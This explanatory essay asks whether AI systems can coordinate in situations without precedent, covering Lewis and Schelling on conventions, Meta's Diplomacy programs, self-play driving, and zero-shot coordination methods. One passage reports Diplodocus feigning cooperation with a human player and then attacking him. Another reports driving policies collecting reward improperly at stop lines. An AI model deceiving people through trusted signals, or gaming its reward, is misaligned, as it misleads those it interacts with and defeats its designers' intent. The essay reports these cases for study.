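# Can AI systems help coordinate in situations without precedent or training examples?

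## What counts as coordinating without precedent

People, organisations or machines coordinate when they fit their choices together in situations where the result for each depends on what the others do. Drivers coordinate on a side of the road, traders on a currency, and friends on a place to meet. Economists and philosophers study such cases mostly with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. Much everyday coordination relies on precedent, an earlier case that the parties know and can use to tell what to expect of each other. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn also rely on earlier cases, since their abilities come from training on examples. This raises a doubt about using them when the parties face a situation for the first time, because if nobody has solved the problem before, there may be nothing for the system to have learned. Whether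 the doubt is justified depends a good deal on what "no examples" means.

### Coordination problems, equilibria and conventions

Suppose A and B want to have dinner together but cannot talk beforehand. There are two restaurants, and neither person cares which one they go to as long as they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) presents this case in a table, where the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

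| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem because each party's best choice depends on what the other chooses, and several joint outcomes are possible. Two of the four cells are equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one per party, in which no party would gain by changing its choice alone. If both diners are at Luigi's and A switches to Fabio's, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Most later writers start from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which requires a coordination problem to have at least two equilibria in which any party that changed its choice alone would be worse off. With only one, Lewis thought, the parties could more or less reason their way to it. The parties' interests need not coincide perfectly. A may slightly prefer Luigi's,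 as long as meeting matters much more.

A convention is one of several workable equilibria that a group follows because its members expect each other to. Lewis took an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for some years the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes. Both parties wanted to be reconnected, but this worked only if one called back while the other waited. Residents settled on having the original caller call back. Having the other person call back, or the older of the two, would have worked nearly as well.

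That arbitrariness makes coordination hard for a newcomer, human or machine, because nobody can deduce Oberlin's rule from the payoffs. Game theorists have tried to derive the choice among equilibria from rationality alone, but the best-known attempt, by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, has each of the two diners pick a restaurant at random. The information needed to choose has to come from human psychology or from experience.

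### What one past success is worth

If two parties each pick at random from *n* options that nobody can tell apart, they match with probability 1/*n*. That is 10 per cent of the time with ten options and 1 per cent with a hundred. Suppose they have matched once and both saw it. If each then repeats the successful choice with probability 0.98, they match again at least 96 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.98), however many options there are.

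Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out the best way to play repeated games of this sort when the partners have identical preferences. Their players use precedents as focal points, and in early rounds they may make moves that look clearly inferior in the hope of creating a useful precedent. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe two of the cases. With two options and no shared names for them, each partner tosses a coin every round until they match, and then they keep to what worked. With three options they can do better. If their first choices don't match, they can use that failure as a precedent, because both of them observed it. Each partner rules out the two options they chose, which leaves both with the same third option, so they are certain to match in round two.

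People manage this only up to a point. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports optimal learning when the task made few mental demands and little information was available. Irrelevant information and complexity hindered learning, and some subjects missed the best strategy even when there was only one.

How much precedent the parties need also depends on the stakes. In one of Lewis's examples, two parties get 3 each if both join a venture and 1 each if both stay out. If only A goes in, both lose 26, and if only B goes in, both get 0. If *p* is A's confidence that B will go in, A should go in only if 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above 0.9. If A is only 80 per cent sure that B will go in, A should stay out. Coordination is even harder in large groups. Lewis imagines a millionaire who will divide a fortune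 among a thousand men if every one of them sends in $10, but who will keep the money if even one does not. Lewis would keep his $10. If each man independently had a 99 per cent chance of paying, the chance that all thousand would pay is less than 1 in 20,000.

A precedent can be followed in more than one way. Suppose that A called B yesterday, the line dropped, and A called back. Today B calls A and the line drops again. Both "A calls back" and "the original caller calls back" continue yesterday's pattern, but today the original caller is B. Lewis thought that countless such analogies are always available, since no problem recurs exactly, and that precedents work only because people notice mostly the same few and ignore the rest.

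Goyal and Janssen argue that after a first match, repeating the same choice and alternating between the two options are equally good plans for the pair, so one partner may repeat while the other alternates. Any finite history fits infinitely many rules. They conclude that rational players can learn a new convention only if they already share another one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden similarly holds that partners need common standards for which patterns to carry forward, and that acquiring those standards is itself a coordination problem.

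So even ordinary coordination by precedent involves generalising from old cases to a new one. Since everybody has to do this, the greater worry about a machine should be that it may generalise differently from the people it works with.

### How people manage without precedent

The economist Thomas Schelling put unfamiliar coordination problems to people who could not communicate, and described the results in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one informal experiment, he asked 42 people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win if they matched a partner given the same instruction. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each had tossed a coin. When he asked people to pick a time and place to meet a friend in New York City, most chose noon at Grand Central Station.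 Schelling called such an option a focal point because it stands out to all parties, so they can converge on it without talking.

Lewis remarks that an option can stand out even by being uniquely bad, so long as people notice what makes it unique and expect each other to notice. He explains that some people may pick the conspicuous option as a last resort, others pick it because they expect those people to, and still others pick it because they expect others to have that expectation. Lewis treats precedent as one way for an option to stand out, in which people notice it because it worked last time.

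The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to this explanation, arguing that noticing a conspicuous option gives nobody a reason to choose it, because nobody knows whether the others will. Her objection seems fair for ideal reasoners, but it doesn't undermine Schelling's results. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, an experimental paper on options with conspicuous labels, reports a more practical limit. When the payoffs were equal, the labels often led players to coordinate, as in earlier work. When one option paid one player even slightly more than the other, the labels helped much less, and players often failed to coordinate. Real negotiations nearly always contain some such difference, so Schelling's figures probably overstate how well people can coordinate without talking.

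Talking is the obvious remedy. Lewis treats agreement as an especially effective way of producing the expectations that coordination needs, even without a binding promise. If A says "I'll be at Luigi's" and B hears it, each now has a selfish reason to go there. A shared signal can also help. Suppose the payoffs in the dinner example change so that A gets 2 and B gets 1 at Luigi's, and the reverse at Fabio's. In one equilibrium, each diner randomises separately, leaning towards their favourite restaurant, but they meet only four times in nine and average 2/3 each. If both instead watch one coin toss and use it to choose the restaurant, they always meet and average 3/2 each. This requires no precedent, but the diners must agree to follow the coin.

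Lewis also describes a case that falls between having a precedent and lacking one. One person tells another a story in which some passengers lose each other on the subway and find each other again, by luck, at Charles Street. Later the teller and the listener lose each other in the same way, and both go to Charles Street. The story can guide them even if it is false and neither of them believes it, as long as each knows it and expects the other to know it. People who share a culture share many stories, so a situation that is new to them is rarely new in every respect.

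### The argument that learned systems cannot help

The strongest version of the argument against AI is that the training data do not settle what a system should output for a case far from all its examples. Training adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, but countless rules fit those examples equally well and disagree about everything else. The disagreement is usually small for a new case that lies among the old ones, so the system can interpolate, or fill in between known points.

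In some fields a system can cope with that because the new case obeys the old laws, just as a bridge of unusual shape is still subject to gravity. No such law determines a convention. The right answer is whatever the other parties are going to do, and they could just as well have done something else. More computing power would not help, because the system lacks a fact about other people that only a record of those people could have supplied, and a first-time situation has no such record. The system's chance of success is therefore back to 1/*n*, and it is worse off than a person, who at least shares a background with the others.

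People who want such systems built also take the shortage of data seriously. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes high-quality task-specific data as "crucial" for training models and warns that such data are hard to get in some areas. It favours automating tasks worth doing at scale over "rare, one-off tasks". *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests collecting data on past mistakes in negotiation, which is possible only where there are past negotiations to draw on.

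But Forethought describes what is scarce as data "or other training signals". Its example of another signal is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that improved through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against or with copies of itself. If something can score the outcome, a system can generate experience that nobody has had. The strong argument leaves out this possibility. It also doesn't follow that a system with no example of a case has nothing to learn from. Schelling's subjects had presumably never played his matching game for money, but they still did much better than chance. They drew on something they already had, and experiments are needed to show whether a trained system can draw on something comparable.

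### Four kinds of missing information

"No examples" can refer to at least four kinds of gap, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The strong argument is most convincing when all four are present.

| What is missing | An instance | What a fair test keeps out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the situation | Two ambulance services face a kind of accident neither has handled | Whole settings: games, layouts, rules |
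| Knowledge of the partners' conventions | A newcomer to Oberlin understands telephones but not who rings back | Partners who learned their habits elsewhere |
| Knowledge of how people behave or what they want | A council plans a bus route for a district it has never surveyed | Whole populations of people |
| Any record of which outcomes were good | A group wants a joint statement on a question where nobody has rated one | Whole topics, with participants judging the results |

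All these tests are held-out tests, in which researchers keep some cases out of the training data and score the system on those. What a good score means depends on how they divide the cases. For example, a dataset might contain ten thousand rounds of one game among the same hundred players. Setting aside a random tenth of the rounds tests whether the system has understood that game and those players, since the training data still contains plenty of precedents for every test round. Setting aside ten of the players tests it on strangers, and if the data covers several games, setting aside a whole game tests it on a new situation. The difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. The larger the shift, the closer the test comes to a situation that is truly without precedent.

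To test coordination in new situations, the held-out setting has to differ from the training settings in a way that changes the right choice. A change in appearance alone, such as a different board color, does not count. Language models are harder to test because a game that appears in a textbook may well have been in their training data. Inventing a game, or altering the payoffs of a familiar one, is safer than assuming that a model has never read about an existing one.

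Evaluators also need to choose partners carefully, because a system that plays with copies of itself can score perfectly without having learned anyone else's conventions. The copies share every arbitrary habit. Suppose a laboratory trains many pairs of agents separately on the ten-option matching game, and each pair settles on an option at random. Every pair scores 100 per cent when its members play together, but if researchers swap partners between pairs, the average drops to about 10 per cent. This swap is called cross-play, and it tests zero-shot coordination, the ability to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without joint practice. Evaluators should score the first encounter. Haller and Crawford's partners with three options could be certain of matching by the second round, so an average over fifty rounds mostly measures how quickly a pair builds a precedent.

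When the training data lacks information about people's behaviour or wishes, the final test needs real participants from a group absent from that data. Simulated people are a poor substitute, particularly if they were built from the same data as the system, because they will tend to share its mistakes. Letting the system ask participants what they want is fair and often sensible, but their answers then count as information it received, and a good result is better evidence of its ability to learn by asking than of its ability to predict.

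A missing record of good outcomes is the hardest of the four to handle, because it removes the standard for judging the system as well as the training data. Researchers can fix a goal in advance, such as the group's total payoff, and measure that. They can also choose a topic on which the system never saw a rating and have participants judge its results and a human's attempt at the same task, without knowing which is which. In all these tests, the choice of comparison matters as much as how the data is divided. Beating the chance rate of 1/*n* is a low bar, because strangers with no precedent can match three times in four when choosing heads or tails.

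## Learning to play Diplomacy without human games

Self-play works very well in purely competitive games such as Go, where players don't have to coordinate with a partner. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) tried it on Diplomacy, a board game in which players compete but can hardly win without each other's help.

### The rules that matter

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet per centre. If the survivors agree to a draw, a common scoring rule divides the square of each player's centre count by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres against two rivals with 12 each scores 100/388, or about 26 per cent. Seven equally good players average one-seventh,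 so 14.3 per cent is parity for every seven-player score below.

Each turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal the orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit's hold or move, or help carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a lone defender, but an attacker with one support can. The support order has to match the other unit's order exactly. If an army in the Ruhr supports a move from Burgundy to Belgium and the army in Burgundy goes to Picardy instead, the support has no effect. Players can support one another's units, and they spend much of the game arranging this.

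In ordinary Diplomacy, players arrange cooperation by talking between turns. In the version without messages, called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their orders. A player might support a neighbour's unit that is in no danger, just to show goodwill.

A unit has about 26 legal orders on average and a player may have up to 17 units, so one turn often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. Earlier programs narrowed these down by learning from people which orders were worth considering. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built one called SearchBot. They trained a neural network to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot takes the orders the network rates most likely for each player and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. Its average score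 was 26.6 per cent in 116 anonymous games on the webDiplomacy site, where it ranked 17th of 901 players.

### How DORA learns

SearchBot had plenty of precedent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, gave their program DORA the rules and the scoring system but no human games at all. DORA has two neural networks, both random at the start. The value network estimates each player's final score from the position on the board, and the proposal network suggests orders. After a short warm-up on random legal orders, copies of DORA play each other, and on every turn the program goes through the same steps:

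1. The proposal network draws 250 actions for each player (an action is a full set of orders, one per unit), and the program keeps the 50 it rates most likely.
2. The program works out which board would follow from a given combination of actions, and the value network scores that board. This turns the current turn into a small game with known payoffs.
3. A procedure called regret matching approximates an equilibrium of the small game.
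4. A double-oracle search looks for better actions outside the list. If it finds one, the program adds it and recomputes the equilibrium.
5. The copies play their parts of the equilibrium, except that about one time in ten they try a random action from the list. Training then moves the value network's estimate towards the equilibrium's expected score, and the proposal network towards the actions that the equilibrium uses.

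Regret matching starts every action with a regret of zero. In each of 256 rounds, each player draws an action from their current mixture, the set of probabilities they assign to their actions. The program then calculates what each alternative would have scored against the other players' draws and compares it with the mixture's score. If the mixture scored 0.20 and an alternative would have scored 0.26, that alternative's regret rises by 0.06. In the next round, players choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so regrets of 0.06 and 0.02 give probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these mixtures approaches an equilibrium. There is no such guarantee with Diplomacy's seven players, but researchers use the method because it has worked well in practice.

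The value network's target comes from this update rule:

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r(s) + γ Σ σ(a)V(f(s, a))]

Here *s* is the current board, V(s) is its estimated value, *r* is any immediate score, and σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players jointly choose the orders *a*. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and γ discounts later scores. The function *f* gives the next board, given everyone's orders. DORA needs an exact *f*, which Diplomacy's rules provide.

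The double-oracle search looks for good actions to add to the program's list, because the program can't learn an action that never gets onto it. In one game, an earlier version of the program played France and moved an army next to Austria's supply centres. Austria had more than four million legal actions, and only two would dislodge that army. Neither was on the program's list, so it rated the position as strong for France. Human opponents quickly spotted the flaw. Random sampling would almost never find such an action, so the search makes small changes to actions that are already good. It picks a place on the map, gives new orders to the player's units around it, and tests about 1,000 variations. The final version of DORA proposes the Austrian reply without any extra search.

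### Two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Five leading players of this version took part, including the top-ranked player on webDiplomacy, and they could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the games that counted. Over 26 games, DORA averaged 87 per cent. After a correction for luck the figure was 78 per cent, which is still far above an even score. (Good players randomise to avoid being predictable, and the correction removes what DORA gained or lost when its own random draw happened to suit the opponent's orders.)

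The researchers trained a second program solely to exploit DORA, and it won about 90 per cent of its games against DORA. Still, DORA beat the best human players available without having seen a human game, which shows that simulated practice can substitute for experience of a situation.

It could do so here partly because conventions matter little in two-player games of pure opposition. Every equilibrium of such a game guarantees a player the same minimum expected result whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. Leal (2026) shows this in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, using five games small enough to solve completely. Leal could steer self-play towards a chosen equilibrium, but against a perfect opponent the choice changed the expected result by no more than about 0.0001.

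### Seven players

With seven players, the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA on the full game and tested single agents in games against six copies of another agent. They also repeated the training from a different random start, which let them test two versions of DORA in cross-play.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score (parity 14.3%) |
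|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A difference in skill cannot explain these numbers. If SearchBot were simply the weaker player, a lone DORA among six SearchBots should score above parity, but it scores below. The two versions of DORA provide stronger evidence, because they use the same method and differ only in their random start, yet each does badly when it plays alone among copies of the other. More than two training runs would be better, but the gaps are many times larger than the statistical error.

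This can happen because of the support rule. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Germany has one in the Ruhr, and both want to force a third player's army out of Belgium, which borders both provinces. One of them has to attack while the other supports.

| | Germany attacks | Germany supports France |
|---|---|---|
| **France attacks** | Both attacks fail | France takes Belgium |
| **France supports Germany** | Germany takes Belgium | Nothing happens |

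The two successful cells are both equilibria as long as each player would rather the other took Belgium than leave it to the defender. This is Oberlin's telephone problem. Seven copies of one program solve it easily because they share their habits. But the southern army might always attack in one training run, and the northern one in another. When programs from the two runs meet, both armies attack or both support, and the defender keeps Belgium. If the players also have to settle on one of two targets, there are four arrangements, and partners who choose independently at random pick the same one only a quarter of the time. A full game contains many such choices.

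*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the training goal does not distinguish between the interchangeable conventions that self-play might pick. More training therefore cannot correct the choice.

Starting from human play helps, but the benefit fades with further training. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent whose networks had first learned from human games, and kept its human-trained proposals fixed during the practice games. When they stopped training early, a single copy scored 36.3 per cent among six SearchBots. With six times as much training, its score fell to 28.4 per cent, presumably because it had become better at playing against itself while drifting away from the way people play.

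### Keeping the program close to human play

The remedy was to keep a pull towards human play throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built a program called Diplodocus on this idea. They first trained a policy, τ, to imitate the better players in about 46,000 online games. Each simulated player then chose its own policy, π, to maximise

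expected score − λ × D(π, τ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the actions that π plays of log(π/τ). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when π favours actions that people almost never choose. With λ at zero the penalty disappears, and the program looks for an equilibrium as DORA does. When λ is very large, only the penalty counts and the program just imitates people.

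If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ × exp(*Q*/λ), where τ is the probability that people choose the action, *Q* is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play. Suppose people choose a safe action 90 per cent of the time and a bold one 10 per cent, and the expected scores are 0.20 and 0.25. The program plays the bold action about 15 per cent of the time with λ at 0.1, and about 94 per cent of the time with λ at 0.01. But if people chose the bold action only once in a million turns, the program would still play it very rarely with λ at 0.01. The penalty therefore lets the program choose among actions people take, but discourages actions people almost never take unless they bring a large gain.

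*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, the 2021 paper that introduced the penalty in Diplomacy, found that a program could play more like humans without playing worse. In its experiments, a λ of 0.001 gave scores about 5 per cent higher than no penalty and predicted human moves about 6 per cent better. At a λ of 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played much more strongly. This makes sense because the value of an order in Diplomacy depends on what neighbouring players do.

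Diplodocus uses a range of λ values instead of a single one. To predict the other players' moves, it models them as a mixture, some close to typical human habits and some nearer to optimal play. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, to find a strong reply to the fairly human play it predicts.

In 2022 the researchers tested two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and the organisers paid them by the hour to reduce the temptation to collude. DORA also played, as did BRBot, a program trained to give the best reply to the imitation policy. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, including both people and programs, who played at least five games.

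| Program | Average score over 50 games | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High (higher λ in training) | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low (lower λ in training) | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that, with errors this large, the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to explain by chance.

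Although DORA had never seen a human game, it did about as well as an average participant, since its 13 per cent is within the margin of error of parity. Its lack of human conventions explains only part of the gap between it and Diplodocus. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One said that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", which is consistent with a lack of human conventions, but another found easily avoidable blunders even when it was working alone. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as their preferred partner, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak.

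Diplodocus went beyond copying precedents despite its human anchor. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's later Diplomacy research. As Germany, usually a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and used an opening that relied on France not attacking. Most French players didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, it moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which players normally read as an act of war, and then repeatedly supported his units where they needed no support. Zijlstra took this as an offer to cooperate and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus attacked. It had evidently learned what such signals mean to people well enough to exploit them, so its grasp of human conventions did not make it trustworthy.

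### How much human data it takes

In 2022, simulation could replace experience of the game, but knowledge of the partners' conventions still had to come from people. Later work on Diplomacy has continued to anchor programs to human play. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model for the version without messages, using an equilibrium anchored to a policy that imitates people. In a population of programs it scored 23.0 per cent, against 20.8 for Cicero (Meta's program for the game with messages) and 5.7 for DORA, but it was not tested against people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports the same drift in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where the unanchored policy did worse the more closely its partner kept to human conventions.

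Diplodocus's anchor required tens of thousands of human games, so Diplodocus was not working without examples. Research on driving suggests that far less human data can be enough. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars for the equivalent of about 60 years of driving, rewarding them only for reaching their destination safely. They then tested each policy in recordings of real traffic held out from training and counted the collisions it caused.

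| Training | Scenarios with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation of 30 minutes of human driving | 12.5% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 1.6% |
| Self-play without human driving | 2.1% |
| Self-play anchored to 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% |
| Self-play anchored to 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving was very useful as an anchor for self-play, though nearly useless on its own, presumably because the policy had already learned to drive through self-play and only needed the recordings to learn which way of driving people expect. Using 30 hours brought no clear further gain on this measure. Nobody seems to have measured how few human games would be enough for Diplomacy, where the conventions are probably more numerous and harder to see in a small sample.

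The simulated cars also used more real-world data than the half hour, since their roads, starting positions and destinations all came from recorded traffic. The recorded drivers in the test could not react to the car, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to it. On the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

### When nobody can write the simulator

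Unlike Diplomacy, driving has no rulebook that determines what happens next, so a simulator has to approximate it, and policies trained by self-play will exploit the approximation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained without human data on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They got through intersections without collisions in constructed tests, but they also found ways to collect reward improperly at traffic-light stop lines and ignored stop signs. They relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as one would expect after practice with copies that always give way at the right moment. Gigaflow, a much larger self-play project, produced more robust driving, but *SPACeR* (2025) still lists divergence from human behaviour among the main obstacles to using such methods on real roads.

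For many first-time problems, no one can build even an approximate simulator. Suppose two hospitals want to merge their emergency departments. DORA's method would need the function *f*, which here would predict how staff, patients and insurers react to each possible decision, and a score for the result. Those reactions are a large part of what the hospitals don't know. A team could guess at them and run self-play on the guesses, but the program would then learn to handle the guessed reactions, which might differ from the real ones.

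The human anchor also has trouble with unprecedented situations, because there is no record of how people handle them. This may matter less than it seems, since people have no settled conventions for a program to violate in a game that nobody has played. Like Schelling's subjects, they fall back on whatever stands out to them. A program would then need to know what stands out to people in general, and it isn't obvious that it could learn this from self-play or from records of past games in another setting.

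## Cooperating with partners and settings never met in training

Self-play prepares an agent for partners that play the way it does, which is why each version of DORA did badly among copies of the other. In Diplomacy and driving, researchers fixed this with human data. Since 2020, several groups have looked for methods that don't need human data. They have worked mostly with purely cooperative games, where failures are easier to interpret because all players receive the same reward. If two agents score well with their training partners but badly with each other, the cause can't be a conflict of interest, so they have probably learned different conventions.

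### Choosing what a stranger would also choose

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) give the example of two strangers who each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. The levers have no names or shared order, so the strangers can't tell the nine apart.

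Two agents that train together by self-play soon settle on one of the nine levers and score 1 every time. But as in the ten-option matching game, separately trained pairs settle on different levers, so in cross-play they match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Strangers would do much better choosing the 0.9 lever, which both can find because it is the only one of its kind. They would give up only a tenth of the prize. Lewis similarly remarked that an option can stand out by being uniquely bad.

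Other-play is a change to self-play that leads agents to this choice. It looks for the policy

π* = argmax E[J(π¹, φ(π²))], with φ drawn at random from Φ

where π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, J is their expected score, and Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the score the two parts get together. Other-play maximises the average score when φ shuffles the second player's labels.

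| Policy for both players | Self-play score | Other-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull one particular lever that pays 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Each toss a coin between that lever and the 0.9 lever | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-play training gives each agent a new random relabelling at the start of every episode (one play of the game) and is otherwise the same as self-play. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, agents trained by other-play chose the 0.9 lever both with their training partners and with agents they had not trained with.

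### What other-play assumes

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues assume is supplied. Listing them is easy for levers, but *OvercookedV2* (2025), which applies the method to a cooking game, points out that the symmetries there depend on each kitchen's layout, so no single list covers the whole game. In a new situation, someone would have to work out which differences matter before training could start. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) describes a way to make separately trained agents compatible without the list, by including enough randomness in training. In the card game Hanabi, these agents also scored very well. In two other games, though, the amount of randomness that made all training runs agree also made the agents play extremely badly.

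The method also assumes that the partner uses it. Hu and colleagues argue that a player whose partner uses other-play can do no better than to use it too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes their optimality proof as informal. People don't choose this way, and they sometimes do better as a result. Heads and tails have symmetrical payoffs, so two other-play agents would match half the time. Two of Schelling's subjects would match about three times in four, because they could use the names, which other-play deliberately ignores.

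Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints about colour or number. A perfect score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the researchers used these swaps as the symmetries. For each method they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random starts each.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
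|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Self-play with card prediction and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard. It helped slightly more than other-play, apparently because it led agents to rely on what the hints actually revealed. Without either addition, one agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

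Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The gap is large, though the test was small. The result also casts some doubt on cross-play as a measure. The self-play agent had averaged about 21 points with agents that differed from it only in their random start, and agents trained by the same method can share habits that people don't have.

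### Practising with varied partners

An agent can practise with partners who follow different arbitrary conventions, rather than avoid such conventions itself. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver the cooked soup, and both get the same reward for each delivery. They can block each other, so they need conventions even for walking past each other.

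Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. It saves each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, which makes 96 partners. A new agent then trains with all of them. The saved partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. They follow different conventions because their training began from different random starts, and the versions saved earlier are less skilled.

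The agent did much better because its training included unskilled partners. When Strouse and colleagues paired it with a model that imitates human players, the team delivered 10.6 soups per episode, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with fully trained partners. With partners that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that practises only with experts apparently learns to wait for help that beginners don't give.

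The researchers then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and participants preferred it to every alternative. One alternative had trained with a model of human play, so training with varied artificial partners worked better here than training with a model based on human data. However, that model had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues also used a human imitation model in tests to help choose agents for the study, although the agents never trained with it.

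Random starts don't always produce enough variety. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, placed four agents on a small grid and rewarded them for reaching four different destinations, which can be divided among them in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 in cross-play. Kang and colleagues' method penalises practice partners for entering certain states, and keeps changing which ones, so the partners have to find other ways of doing the task. Agents trained with those partners scored 957 in cross-play. Success with new partners seems to depend on how many different conventions the agent meets in training, and a large population may contain only a few.

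### Practising in many settings

In all of these experiments, the agents trained in the same setting where researchers tested them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) reversed the approach of Strouse and colleagues by training an agent only with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen each time. Their generator starts from the walls of the five kitchens researchers usually use and moves the pots, ingredients, plates and delivery points around, and it can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The researchers kept those five standard kitchens out of training.

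Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why training in varied kitchens helps an agent work with unfamiliar partners. In the game, a red and a blue agent must each reach a different one of two green squares. If the positions never change, the agents may learn "red goes up, blue goes down" in one training run and the reverse in another. If the positions change in every episode, neither rule works for long, and the agents have to learn something more general, such as heading for whichever square the other agent leaves free. On a layout absent from training and with an unfamiliar partner, Jha and colleagues' agent scored 0.93, compared with about 0.96 for perfect play.

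Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored zero in 100 new kitchens. They had learned sequences of movements that fitted one floor plan. Agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation could still make soup together. Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, even though the latter had trained in those kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, a single-kitchen method that adds randomness to the practice partner, but participants rated it less frustrating and more adaptable than E3T, and it bumped into them less. It tended to get out of people's way, so it probably made fewer deliveries.

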